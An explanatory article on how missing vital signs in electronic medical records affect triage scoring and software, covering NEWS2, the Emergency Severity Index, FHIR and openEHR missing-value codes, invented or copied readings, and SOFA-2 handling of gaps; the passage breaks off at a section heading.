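# Missing vital signs in electronic medical records and what they should do to AI triage

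## Triage, vital signs and missing data

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this when patients arrive, based on their complaints, their appearance, and a few bodily measurements called vital signs. Software now does part of this work. The simplest programs add up points under fixed clinical rules. Others apply a statistical model, or a language model of the kind behind chatbots, to the electronic medical record to estimate a patient's risk or suggest how urgently they need care. All of these programs use vital signs as inputs, but the record often lacks one or more. If a program's designer handles missing values badly, the program can move a sick patient down the queue.

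### What triage decides

Triage decides the order in which patients are seen. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues, 2011) points out that a department with no queue does not need it. Most modern triage scales have five levels. For each level, the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales set a time within which a doctor should see the patient. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), on which level 1 is the most urgent, sets no such times. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the ESI.

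Under-triage assigns a patient too low an urgency and leaves someone sick in the waiting room. Over-triage assigns too high an urgency and gives a bed or a nurse's time to someone who could have waited. Both are common. The handbook puts nurses' accuracy with the ESI at 59%, so software graded against nurses' categories is being compared with labels that are often wrong. The evidence behind the scales was also thin for a long time. Farrohknia and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2009 and rated the evidence "limited" at best.

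On a hospital ward, a nurse measures the same patient repeatedly to look for change. Triage scales do not serve that purpose, and the Emergency Nurses Association tells staff not to change the ESI level once a physician has seen the patient. This difference matters for missing data because a ward patient with no blood pressure reading at noon probably has one from the morning, while a patient at the triage desk may have no earlier reading.

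### The four vital signs

Respiratory rate is the number of breaths a minute, which staff often count by eye. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) calls a raised rate "a powerful sign of acute illness". Pain, acid in the blood and sepsis elsewhere in the body (organ failure caused by the response to an infection) all raise it, so the cause isn't always in the lungs. A slow rate suggests that something, often a drug, is depressing the brain. Staff also often skip this measurement. *Dyspnea Management in Patients Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2025) found that only 61.4% of patients who came to a Swiss hospital short of breath had a respiratory rate in their records.

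Oxygen saturation is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, estimates it with light. The reading depends on both the heart and the lungs.

Systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure as the heart contracts, is the most important blood pressure figure in acute illness. A low or falling value may mean blood loss, sepsis or a failing heart. Some healthy people normally have a systolic pressure below 100 mmHg, though, so an old reading in the record can help show whether a low value is usual for the patient.

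Temperature matters in both directions. Fever points to infection, but in severe sepsis a low temperature is just as worrying as a high one.

Pulse rate and level of consciousness complete the usual set of six vital signs. Some life-threatening conditions leave the vital signs normal, as Farrohknia and colleagues note, so nurses also ask about symptoms and history.

### NEWS2: points and thresholds

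An early warning score gives each vital sign points for how abnormal it is and adds up the points. NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, is the one NHS England endorses for acutely ill adults, and the Royal College of Physicians still lists it as the latest version. It does not apply to children under 16 or pregnant patients. Staff score each measurement from 0 to 3 and add 2 points if the patient is on supplemental oxygen.

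| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate (per minute) | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 1 (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 2 (%) | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 86–87, or 93–94 on oxygen | 84–85, or 95–96 on oxygen | ≤83, or ≥97 on oxygen |
| Air or oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 |
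| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | New confusion, or responds only to voice, only to pain, or not at all |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 |

Scale 2 is for patients whose blood tests have confirmed that they retain carbon dioxide, most often because of chronic lung disease. Too much oxygen harms them, so their target oxygen saturation is 88–92%. All other patients are scored on Scale 1.

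The total, or a single extreme value, then sets the response:

| NEWS2 result | Clinical risk | Response | Minimum monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | Ward-based; from 1 point up, a registered nurse assesses the patient | Every 12 hours at 0; every 4–6 hours at 1–4 |
| 3 in any single measurement | Low to medium | Urgent review, usually by a ward doctor | Hourly |
| 5–6 | Medium | Urgent assessment by a clinician skilled in acute illness | Hourly |
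| 7 or more | High | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills | Continuous |

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) recommends that a clinician assess hospital patients with a new score of 5 or 6 within 60 minutes, and those with a new score of 7 or more within 30 minutes.

Outcome data support the threshold at 5. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those who arrived with a score of 0–4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those at 5–6 and 27.6% of those at 9 or above. A score of 3 on a single parameter used to rank the same as a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians lowered its ranking after an analysis of a large patient dataset showed that escalating care for a single 3 would have raised the workload by 40% and caught only 3% more adverse outcomes.

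### The ESI: where vital signs come in

The ESI has no points. The nurse works through four decision points in order and stops early for the sickest patients.

- Decision point A: does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? If so, level 1.
- Decision point B: is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, usually level 2.
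- Decision point C: how many kinds of resource (laboratory tests, imaging, intravenous fluids and so on) will staff need before they can discharge, admit or transfer the patient? Two or more make level 3, one makes level 4, none makes level 5.
- Decision point D: does an adult have a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%? If so, the nurse reconsiders and may raise the urgency.

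Vital signs formally enter triage last, at decision point D, as a check on patients already judged fairly stable, although a nurse may need them at points A or B too. Point D sets no adult limit for blood pressure or temperature. Respiratory rate is especially important. In an Iranian study cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, 88.7% of the 551 patients whom staff moved up from level 3 to level 2 were breathing too fast. Without a respiratory rate, many such patients might stay at level 3.

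The handbook says nurses should not delay treatment to measure a patient who is plainly failing, and the resuscitation team takes the readings later. For anyone who seems well enough for levels 3 to 5, the nurse needs a complete set of vital signs, because patients without one are at risk of under-triage. The handbook's example is an alert elderly patient with dizziness whose heart rate turns out to be 32. A record with no vital signs may therefore belong to a critically ill patient or to someone with a minor complaint such as a sore throat.

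### How a reading comes to be missing

A vital sign may be missing because staff never attempted the measurement, had no working equipment, or tried with working equipment and got nothing, which is called an unobtainable reading. The patient may have refused, or someone may have taken the reading and never entered it. A filled field may also be missing data for practical purposes if the number is too old to describe the patient now.

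Different reasons for a missing vital sign call for different actions. The Royal College of Physicians accepts an incomplete score where there is no equipment, but wants an immediate response where staff used the equipment and could not get a reading. If a patient refuses, staff need to talk to them and perhaps try again once they are calmer. A reading that nobody entered still exists on a monitor or a scrap of paper, and someone can find it. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) makes the same distinction between values that nobody measured and values that nobody documented.

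Staff may not attempt a measurement for several reasons, and a blank in the record doesn't show which one applied. *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers* (2025) reports observations of children's consultations at primary health centres in Rwanda, where staff skipped respiratory rate more often than any other sign. Some saw no breathing trouble and thought the count unnecessary, while others were short of time or forgot. Some reported having no timer, although every tablet in the study had an app for counting breaths.

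How long a vital sign reading stays current depends on the patient. As a rough guide, under NEWS2's monitoring intervals a three-hour-old blood pressure is still current for a patient who last scored 2 but well out of date for one who last scored 5.

### Three statistical kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the probability that a value is missing depends on. Donald Rubin devised this scheme, and *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (2025) states it compactly. Let M equal 1 when a value is missing, X be everything the record contains, and Y be the missing value.

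Data are missing completely at random when P(M | X, Y) = P(M), meaning that every patient has the same chance of a gap. Suppose a faulty connection drops one temperature in fifty, whoever the patient is. The recorded temperatures are then a representative sample of all those taken.

Data are missing at random when P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X), meaning that, given the recorded data X, the chance that a value is missing (M) does not depend on the value itself (Y). Despite the name, the gaps may follow a strong pattern, provided that the recorded data fully explain it. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, illustrate this with simulated blood pressures. They removed the readings of 80% of young people without cardiovascular disease and 10% of elderly people with it. The missing pressures were lower on average because young,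 healthy people have lower blood pressure. But among people of the same age group and disease status, missing and recorded pressures were similar, so the recorded ones could be used to estimate the missing ones.

Data are missing not at random when the missing value affects its own chance of being missing, even among patients whose records otherwise match, so that P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X). For example, an automatic cuff may fail to register a very low blood pressure. The lowest pressures are then missing from the record, and an estimate based on similar patients with readings will be too high.

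Gaps in real data can be hard to classify. In the dataset behind *Machine learning models powered by emergency medical services data enhance stroke triage* (2026), ambulance crews recorded a temperature in about 7% of encounters and emergency departments in over 93%. If crews seldom take temperatures whatever the patient's condition, the setting explains the gap and the data are missing at random. If they take one when a patient's skin feels hot, but do not record how the skin felt, the data are missing not at random. The record would look the same in both cases. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call the missing-at-random assumption "fundamentally untestable" because checking it would require the missing values. A statistical test can show that gaps are unlikely to be completely random, but telling the other two explanations apart depends on knowing how the staff work.

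*Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* (2026) adds that clinical records often mix the mechanisms. It also cites a review of 46 studies of methods for filling gaps in health records. Researchers in those studies most often simulated data missing completely at random (63% of cases), which is the easiest mechanism to simulate and the least realistic.

### Informative missingness

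Missingness is informative when a patient's risk is related to whether a value was recorded. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) uses cholesterol as an example. A family doctor who thinks a patient's heart risk is low does not order the test, so patients with no result probably have a better outlook than patients with one, whatever the result was. In an emergency department, missing vital signs can instead indicate higher risk, because staff may rush a collapsing patient past the triage desk without measuring anything.

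*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (2024) uses "informative missingness" as another name for missing not at random, where whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Groenwold uses the term for missingness that is related to the patient's outcome. That sense suits triage better, because a collapsing patient's unmeasured temperature may be normal even though the missing measurement is a sign of danger.

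### False reassurance

False reassurance is an output that suggests low risk only because the data that could show danger are missing. For example, an alert adult breathing air has an oxygen saturation of 95%, a systolic pressure of 108, a pulse of 104 and a temperature of 38.4°C. Each reading scores 1 NEWS2 point. Nobody has counted the respiratory rate, and a program that simply adds up the available points treats the missing value the same as a healthy rate of 16. The total is 4, in the low band, with the next set of observations due in four to six hours. If the patient is taking 26 breaths a minute, the true score is 7, which calls for an emergency assessment by a critical care team.

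## Recording why a value is missing

A blank in the record does not show why a reading is missing. Two open standards for health records, FHIR and openEHR, let staff store a reason in place of the value. Both still allow blanks with no reason given, and everyday charting also produces entries that look like good readings when the real reading is missing.

### The FHIR element dataAbsentReason

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging health records, published by the standards organisation HL7. Each measurement in FHIR is a separate entry, an Observation, with a code for the kind of measurement, the patient, the time and the value. If there is no value, an element named dataAbsentReason can hold a code for the reason. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* lists 15 codes. These eight are the most useful at a triage desk:

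| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| not-performed | Nobody carried out the measurement | No one counted the respiratory rate |
| asked-declined | The source declined to answer | The patient refuses the blood pressure cuff |
| temp-unknown | The value may become known later | A nurse has gone to fetch a thermometer |
| error | A system or workflow fault | The link from the monitor failed |
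| as-text | The content is in the narrative text | A nurse typed "sats 91%" in the notes |
| unsupported | The source system cannot handle this element | The ambulance software has no temperature field |
| masked | Privacy or security rules hide the value | Part of the record is restricted |
| unknown | A value should exist, but nobody knows it | Nobody can say what the reading was |

The other seven mostly concern questions put to patients, fields that do not apply and numbers that software cannot represent.

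None of the 15 codes in HL7's list means that staff tried to take a measurement with working equipment and got no reading, although the Royal College of Physicians wants an immediate response when this happens. The code `not-performed` would be false because staff did try, and `error` suggests an IT fault. HL7 makes the list "extensible", so a hospital can add its own code where no standard one fits.

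### What US Core requires

US Core is HL7's set of FHIR rules for American systems. The *US Core Vital Signs Profile* requires every Observation to have a status, a category, a code, a patient and a time. It must also have either a value or a reason the value is missing, but not both. Blood pressure is a single Observation with two components, each of which needs its own value or reason. In HL7's *BP Data Absent Example*, the systolic pressure is 109 mmHg and the diastolic pressure is missing, with the reason "unknown".

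These rules apply only to Observations that exist. If nobody took a temperature, a hospital's system need not create an Observation for it, and HL7 does not require a system to support dataAbsentReason if it never sends an Observation without a value. HL7's *Must Support* adds that a sender who does not know the reason must leave the element out. A sender who does know it "should" pass it on. HL7 previously wrote "shall", which means an obligation in a technical standard. A system can therefore follow every rule and still send triage software five vital signs and nothing about the sixth.

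The check can also miss an absent oxygen saturation. An Observation with components needs no overall value or reason, which makes sense for blood pressure because the numbers are in the components. But HL7's *US Core Pulse Oximetry Profile* uses components for the oxygen the patient is breathing, so an Observation with an oxygen flow of 4 litres a minute, no saturation and no reason would pass.

### The openEHR null flavour

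The openEHR Foundation's *Data Structures Information Model*, a specification for storing health records, requires a data element without a value to have one of four "null flavour" codes: unknown, no information, masked or not applicable. An optional free-text field, added in 2019, can hold a more specific reason. The four codes are easy to program for but too coarse for triage, and software can't easily act on free text unless the hospital agrees on fixed phrases.

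openEHR reserves null flavours mainly for technical failures, such as faulty equipment. It treats an unconscious patient's failure to answer a question as a normal clinical observation, which the form should offer as one of the possible answers. By that reasoning, a working oximeter that cannot find a pulse in a cold hand has produced a finding, and "attempted, no reading" belongs among the possible results. The finding is then where a program looks for the saturation, although the programmer has to allow for a result that is not a number.

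### An example record

A patient arrives short of breath, on 4 litres of oxygen a minute. At 14:32 the triage nurse tries a probe on both hands and an ear lobe and gets no reading. The same oximeter works on the nurse's own finger. Under US Core, the Observation could look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| status | final |
| category | vital-signs |
| code | 59408-5 and 2708-6, the two codes the profile requires, from the LOINC catalogue of measurements |
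| subject | The patient |
| effectiveDateTime | 2026-12-05T14:32:00Z |
| performer | The triage nurse |
| device | The oximeter |
| valueQuantity | Left out |
| dataAbsentReason | HL7's code "unknown", plus the hospital's own code "attempted-unobtainable" |
| component (LOINC 3151-8, inhaled oxygen flow rate) | 4 L/min |
| note | Both hands and ear tried. Hands cold. Oximeter works on staff member. |

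A receiving system that does not recognise the hospital's code still gets "unknown", which is accurate but does not distinguish this patient from one whom nobody tried to measure. The Observation records the time of the failed attempt, and the oxygen flow still adds 2 points to the NEWS2 score. If a second attempt succeeds at 14:40, the nurse should add a new Observation and keep the old one, because the failure at 14:32 may still matter to whoever assesses the patient. In openEHR, the same entry would have the null flavour "unknown" and describe the attempt in the free-text reason.

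### Invented and copied values

Reason codes don't help when someone has entered a number in place of a missing value. Jackson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, examined 4.4 million complete sets of vital signs from adult inpatients in Oxford and found that 15.0% of temperatures were exactly 36.0 °C, far more than expected. From the spread of the other readings, they estimated that 11.3% of all temperatures were entries of 36.0 in place of the true value, probably because nobody had taken the temperature. All the devices give an error when a measurement fails, so they did not produce the extra readings. The estimate assumes that true temperatures follow a bell-shaped curve, but a second type of curve gave a similar result. Entries of 36.0 were more common when the patient's previous readings had been normal, which suggests that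 staff wrote down what they expected to find.

Under NEWS2, a temperature of 36.0 °C scores 1 point and a temperature of 34.8 °C scores 3. Recording an invented 36.0 °C for a patient whose true temperature is 34.8 °C can therefore hide that the patient is dangerously cold.

Imprecise breathing counts are a milder problem. In Oxford, 62.0% of respiratory rates were even numbers, and Jackson and colleagues estimated that staff had rounded 22.5% to a multiple of two, most likely by counting for 30 seconds and doubling. One more breath in a 30-second count can raise the rate from 20 to 22, which raises its NEWS2 points from 0 to 2. The record also doesn't show whether a nurse counted for a full minute or guessed.

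Software can also create false values. If a database stores a missing respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, systolic pressure, pulse or temperature as zero, NEWS2 gives it 3 points and the total score is too high. Filling the gap with a normal value instead makes the score too low, which gives false reassurance.

Copying old readings can also hide a missing measurement. First Due's ambulance record software can copy the last set of vital signs into a new entry, which it opens for review before saving. If a hurried crew member saves the copy under a new time, the old readings look current and the patient appears stable. By contrast, a model that carries old readings forward in a calculation can at least label them as old.

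### Readings that never reach the field

Skyttberg, Vicente and colleagues (2016), in *How to improve vital sign data quality*, interviewed 16 doctors and nurses from nine Swedish emergency departments and visited three of the departments. All nine hospitals had electronic records, but only four departments entered vital signs directly into them. Three wrote the values on paper and typed them in later, and two stored the paper sheet as a scanned image. One interviewee described dictating vital signs, which ended up as free text. Another recalled a patient who spent hours on a continuous monitor beside the nurses' desk, but staff entered only two sets of readings in the record. Ambulance readings reached the hospital's record only when someone copied them by hand.

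The interviews date from 2014 and 2015, so the proportions may have changed. Where such habits persist, a triage program will treat an oxygen saturation of 84% on a scanned sheet as missing. FHIR's as-text code would at least show that there is a number to look for.

Some systems also don't record a reading until staff sign for it. According to Milton Keynes University Hospital's *Ref 297 Manual vitals* (2018), typed values appear in purple until the user signs for them. A pop-up warns users who try to leave without signing, and the system saves nothing if they leave anyway. Northern Light Health's *Vital Signs Component* (2025) describes a similar step for monitor readings, which stay undocumented until staff review and sign them.

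The risk software eCARTv5 estimates the risk that an adult on a hospital ward will die or need intensive care. AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* states that the program uses data from monitors only after a healthcare professional has confirmed them. This keeps out false readings, such as those from a probe that has slipped off a finger. But a real fall in oxygen saturation does not change the score until someone confirms it, and the nurse may be busy treating that patient. A triage program could let an unconfirmed reading prompt a check but never lower a patient's urgency. eCARTv5 also starts scoring once staff have documented any vital sign, so a patient can have a score without a complete set of vital signs.

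Monitors can sometimes record the reason for a gap automatically. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* analysed recordings from 52 surgical patients wearing wireless sensors. In the median recording, 86% of the heart rate data were available but only 46% of the oxygen saturation data. The system reported a displaced or disconnected sensor for 60% of the missing data and recorded no reason for nearly all the rest.

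### Should the form accept a gap?

Hospital systems differ in how they handle an incomplete set of vital signs. Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, report that SEND, the tablet system used in Oxford, allows incomplete sets, while VitalPAC, used in Portsmouth, discourages them. Wong, Bonnici and colleagues (2015) describe in *SEND* how a nurse scans the patient's wristband, types in the readings and sees the early warning score update alongside earlier values. Both systems record the date and time automatically.

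In Jackson and colleagues' data, only Oxford had missing values. Of the 5.0 million Oxford sets of vital signs they started with, 12.6% lacked at least one, most often temperature (9.4%) and least often oxygen saturation (6.5%). Portsmouth's sets were complete, but that alone does not show that staff measured everything. They may have typed a likely number to get past the screen, or saved nothing when they could not finish a set.

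Staff in Oxford appear to have invented about one temperature in nine, even though SEND accepts gaps. This complicates the usual objection to forced entry, which is that it produces invented values. Habit, haste or the wish for a tidy chart may be enough to make staff invent them. Pimentel and colleagues did not look for invented values in Portsmouth, so their study cannot show whether VitalPAC's stricter approach made the problem worse.

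The risk of compulsory fields is clearest where staff have no way to take a measurement. *Admissions to a Low-Resource Neonatal Unit in Malawi Using a Mobile App* covers 129 newborns. Staff entered their details on a form with mostly compulsory fields, and every baby had a temperature and respiratory rate recorded. Oxygen saturation was optional, and seven babies had no value, probably because there was no pulse oximeter. If that field had been compulsory, staff would have had to make up seven numbers or abandon the form. When heart rate was missing for the same reason, the app asked staff to count it manually.

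A better rule is to require an entry for every vital sign but allow entries other than a number. North Dakota HHS's *myAvatarNX Vitals Entry* (2025) has a simple version, a yes-or-no field for recording that a patient refused to have their vital signs taken. The Seoul emergency department studied in *Machine learning-based suggestion for critical interventions* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) makes vital signs mandatory but lets nurses enter "uncheckable". Staff can then complete the form honestly, and the failed measurement stays visible to the software.

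### How old a reading may be

A program needs the time of measurement to work out a reading's age. Skyttberg and colleagues found that delays between measurement and entry ran from minutes to hours, and that staff corrected the time inconsistently when they were busy. Northern Light Health tells staff to change the chart time to match the monitor's before they sign. FHIR has separate elements for the time a measurement applies to and the time the result became available, but HL7 only requires the first to be precise to the day, so a blood pressure dated "5 December" could be five minutes old or most of a day old.

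A simple expiry rule is to count a reading as missing once the next one is overdue under the hospital's schedule. *Circadian Blood Pressure Variations Computed From 1.7 Million Measurements* describes Oxford's policy as at least one set of observations every 12 hours, rising to every four hours and then every hour as the readings become more abnormal. One Swedish emergency department aimed to recheck its most urgent patients every 15 to 30 minutes. Readings will often expire before staff replace them. *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* reports that Oxford required a repeat within an hour for at-risk patients, and that a local audit suggested wards did not consistently meet this requirement.

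The rule is circular when the set of readings is incomplete, because the schedule depends on the score and the score depends on the readings. For the patient with a NEWS2 total of 4 and no respiratory rate, a program that set the expiry time from that total would accept the other readings for another four to six hours, although the true score of 7 requires continuous monitoring. Until someone measures the respiratory rate, the program should use the shortest interval that the missing value could require. Expired readings should stay in the record, clearly marked as old.

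### The minimum fields

For each vital sign, a triage system needs four fields:

| Field | What it should hold | FHIR element |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The number and its unit, left out if there is no reading | value |
| Time | When staff took or attempted the measurement, to the minute | effective |
| Source | Who or what produced the reading, how, and whether anyone has confirmed it | performer, device, method, status |
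| Reason if absent | Not attempted, no working equipment, attempted without a reading, refused, or taken but not entered | dataAbsentReason |

Every vital sign that the triage rules use should have an entry with either a value or the reason it is missing, even when nobody attempted the measurement. The source field should distinguish a counted respiratory rate from an estimate, and a new measurement from a copy of an earlier one. If staff do not know why a value is missing, they should be able to choose "unknown" rather than guess.

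## Applying clinical rules to an incomplete set of vital signs

When the Royal College of Physicians published NEWS2 in 2017, it gave staff no specific instructions for a missing vital sign. It added two short paragraphs on the subject in March 2020. Among other clinical rules, some require staff to assume the worst, some count the missing value as normal, and some give no instruction, in which case the result depends on how a programmer codes the calculation.

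### NEWS2 without the equipment

If staff cannot take a measurement because they lack the equipment, the Royal College of Physicians tells them to calculate the NEWS2 score anyway and document it as incomplete. An incomplete score can still trigger a response, either through one extreme value or through the total. NEWS2 never subtracts points, so the missing value can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. A patient who scores 7 without a temperature reading therefore needs an emergency assessment whatever their temperature is.

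Totals just below a trigger are harder to act on when a vital sign is missing. The College advises staff to use clinical judgement, which "might trigger a response at a lower threshold", but it does not say how much lower. A nurse can work with that advice, but a simple scoring program needs a specific number, which its designer has to choose. One missing vital sign can hide up to 3 points, so a designer who wanted to miss nobody would treat an incomplete score of 2 as a possible 5, and would call clinicians to many patients who turned out to be fine.

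The College's rule also doesn't cover the most common gaps. Counting breaths takes only a watch, so a missing respiratory rate is rarely due to a lack of equipment. The College has no rule for a measurement that staff skipped. Presumably it expects them to take it. For the patient described earlier, with a total of 4 and no respiratory rate, that would take about a minute.

Staff outside hospital are more likely to lack equipment, for example in a care home with no oximeter. The College notes that nobody has yet determined NEWS2 thresholds for community settings, so these settings have no agreed threshold to lower.

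### When the equipment gives no reading

The Royal College of Physicians calls for an immediate response to an unobtainable reading, regardless of the rest of the score. This applies even if a patient has five normal measurements and an oximeter that cannot detect a pulse. A failed reading therefore requires a faster response than a new score of 7, for which the College expects an assessment within 30 minutes. The College does not explain the rule, but very poor circulation can prevent both an oximeter and an automatic blood pressure cuff from getting a reading.

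Less serious things, such as cold fingers, nail varnish and shivering, can also interfere with oximeters. The College does not say how many attempts staff should make before they call for help, so each hospital has to decide. Trying the other hand takes very little time, and staff would soon learn to ignore a program that raised the alarm every time a probe slipped.

A blank with no recorded reason fits neither this rule nor the one for missing equipment.

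### When the patient's usual state is unknown

Sometimes staff have a finding but lack the background to interpret it. NEWS2 gives 3 points for new confusion and none for confusion that is normal for the patient. If staff cannot tell which it is, the Royal College of Physicians advises them to assume the confusion is new until someone confirms otherwise. A confused care home resident with dementia who arrives alone therefore scores 3 for confusion, which is enough for an urgent review and hourly observations.

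Under the 2020 guidance, staff can quickly check this assumption by asking a relative or a colleague whether the patient is more confused than usual. If so, a clinician examines the patient for delirium using the 4AT, a short bedside test. If the confusion proves to be the patient's usual state, later scores return to normal.

The Emergency Nurses Association has a similar rule for the ESI. If a patient is confused, lethargic or disoriented and the history is unknown, the nurse assumes that the condition is new and assigns level 2. This will over-triage some people with long-standing dementia. The rule could affect many patients, since altered mental status accounts for 5–10% of emergency visits and up to 40% among older people. Both rules apply only when someone has seen that the patient is confused, so they don't cover a record in which nobody has entered a level of consciousness.

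NEWS2 also keeps patients who may retain carbon dioxide on Scale 1 unless a blood test confirms that they do. In *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues (2020) scored all their Oslo patients on Scale 1 because they had no data on who retained carbon dioxide. They point out that this information is often unavailable at triage.

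For a patient who does retain carbon dioxide, the default can be wrong in either direction:

| Saturation | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Effect of using Scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% on air | 3 points | 0 points | The score is 3 points too high |
| 97% on oxygen | 0 points | 3 points | The score is 3 points too low, and hides that the patient is getting too much oxygen |

The Royal College of Physicians found that staff also often make the opposite mistake, using Scale 2 for patients with chronic obstructive lung disease who have not been shown to retain carbon dioxide. For such a patient, a saturation of 89% on air scores 0 when it should score 3. The College wants hospitals to record any known history of carbon dioxide retention in their own systems, so that staff can use the right scale as soon as the patient arrives.

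### Intensive care scores that count a gap as normal

Intensive care researchers usually make the opposite assumption, that a missing value is normal. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems: brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. Higher totals, up to 24, mean worse organ failure. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the score using records of 3.34 million patients from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. Its main analysis gave a missing organ component 0 points, the score for a normally working organ.

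With missing values scored as 0, the median SOFA-2 score was 3, compared with 7 among patients with complete data. Part of this difference arose because the patients with complete data were sicker. Of these patients, 19.3% died in intensive care, compared with 9.5% of all patients in the analysis. Doctors probably order more tests for the patients they are most worried about.

Users of APACHE, a family of scores that intensive care units use to predict deaths, also normally give a missing measurement no points.

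Some evidence from intensive care supports this approach. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, Ranzani and colleagues compared ways to fill in missing values. Their main method carried the last observation forward if there was one and otherwise assumed a normal value. Scores based on multiple imputation, which predicts plausible values from the rest of the data, were worse at separating patients who died from those who survived. They also found that SOFA-2 predicted deaths about as well in patients with complete data as in the full group.

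According to ACDIS's *Reviewing SOFA-2*, a guide for staff who check hospital records, SOFA-2 has written rules for information missing on the first day or later. The rules go beyond scoring missing values as zero. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* (Hincapié-Osorno, Jaimes and Bouma, 2026) describes two of them. If a hospital cannot measure oxygen in arterial blood, staff may use the saturation from a pulse oximeter instead. They may also assume that a missing coma score is normal, but only under set conditions. The oximeter rule is much safer because it uses a real measurement of the same problem.

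Counting missing data as 0 can also distort a comparison between two scores. In *SOFA-2 reclassification*, Kuzukıran Kocataş (2026) criticises a study comparing SOFA with SOFA-2 on the grounds that the two scores had substantially different amounts of missing data. One of them lacked data for the respiratory component in 30.2% of admissions. If researchers count such gaps as 0, a patient can appear to improve simply because the hospital has switched to another version of the score.

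### Why this misleads at the front door

The values missing in intensive care are mostly different from those missing at triage. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, 27.7% of liver values and 14.2% of clotting values were missing on the first day, while the respiratory and kidney data were more than 99% complete. A doctor who doesn't order a liver test for a patient under constant observation probably has no reason to suspect a liver problem, so a score of 0 is a fair guess. At triage, the missing value is often a respiratory rate or a temperature. Staff may have skipped it because they were busy, and nobody has been watching the patient.

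Intensive care staff also have more time than a triage nurse, who has minutes. A first-day SOFA score usually uses the worst value from the first 24 hours, so a test result missing at noon may be available by evening.

The most important difference is how people use the score. Researchers judge SOFA largely by whether patients who die tend to score higher than patients who survive. If counting missing values as zero lowers many patients' totals by similar amounts, the order of the patients hardly changes and SOFA still appears to perform well. In triage, the total itself matters. A missing vital sign that lowers a NEWS2 score from 7 to 4 changes the response, even if the ranking of all patients is still reasonable.

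Missing measurements can also keep a patient below the SOFA threshold for sepsis. Under the 2016 definition, a patient with an infection has sepsis if new organ failure adds at least 2 points to their SOFA score, but a failing organ that nobody has tested adds none.

Missing vital signs distort qSOFA even more. This short version of SOFA needs no laboratory tests and gives one point each for a respiratory rate of 22 or more, a systolic pressure of 100 mmHg or less, and an altered mental state. Two or more points mark a patient with a suspected infection as high risk. Suppose such a patient is alert and has a systolic pressure of 96, but nobody has counted the respiratory rate. The recorded score is 1, but if the patient is taking 24 breaths a minute, the true score is 2.

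### The ESI: measure first, then assign a level

The Emergency Nurses Association avoids most assumptions about missing values by requiring vital signs to be measured before a triage level is assigned, unless the patient is close to death. It also rejects assigning a preliminary level before assessment. Earlier versions of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) required a full set of vital signs only for patients likely to be assigned level 3. Version 5 extends this requirement to levels 4 and 5, where patients look least ill.

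For some patients, a single reading can decide the level before the nurse ever reaches the vital-sign check at decision point D:

| Patient | Reading | Effect on ESI level |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant, or recently gave birth | Systolic pressure below 90 or above 150 mmHg | Level 2, even with no other symptoms |
| Baby up to 28 days old | Temperature above 38°C | At least level 2 |
| On chemotherapy, or has a transplanted organ | Fever | Level 2 |
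| Mild or moderate breathing difficulty | Respiratory rate and oxygen saturation | Help decide whether the patient is level 2 |

A missing blood pressure can matter under the ESI even though point D sets no limit for it. A woman who gave birth last week and has a systolic pressure of 160 belongs at level 2. If nobody measures it and she has no other warning signs, she may end up at level 4. Software that checks only the three vital signs in point D would not flag the missing blood pressure.

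The ESI has no clear procedure for a reading that arrives late. The association tells nurses to change the level only if the patient's condition changes in the waiting room, and then only to a more urgent level. Suppose a nurse assigns level 3 without a respiratory rate and finds 20 minutes later that the patient is taking 28 breaths a minute. The patient may have been breathing that fast all along, in which case the condition hasn't changed, but it still makes sense to raise the urgency. A program needs a written rule for this because readings do arrive late.

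### The ESI rewritten for software

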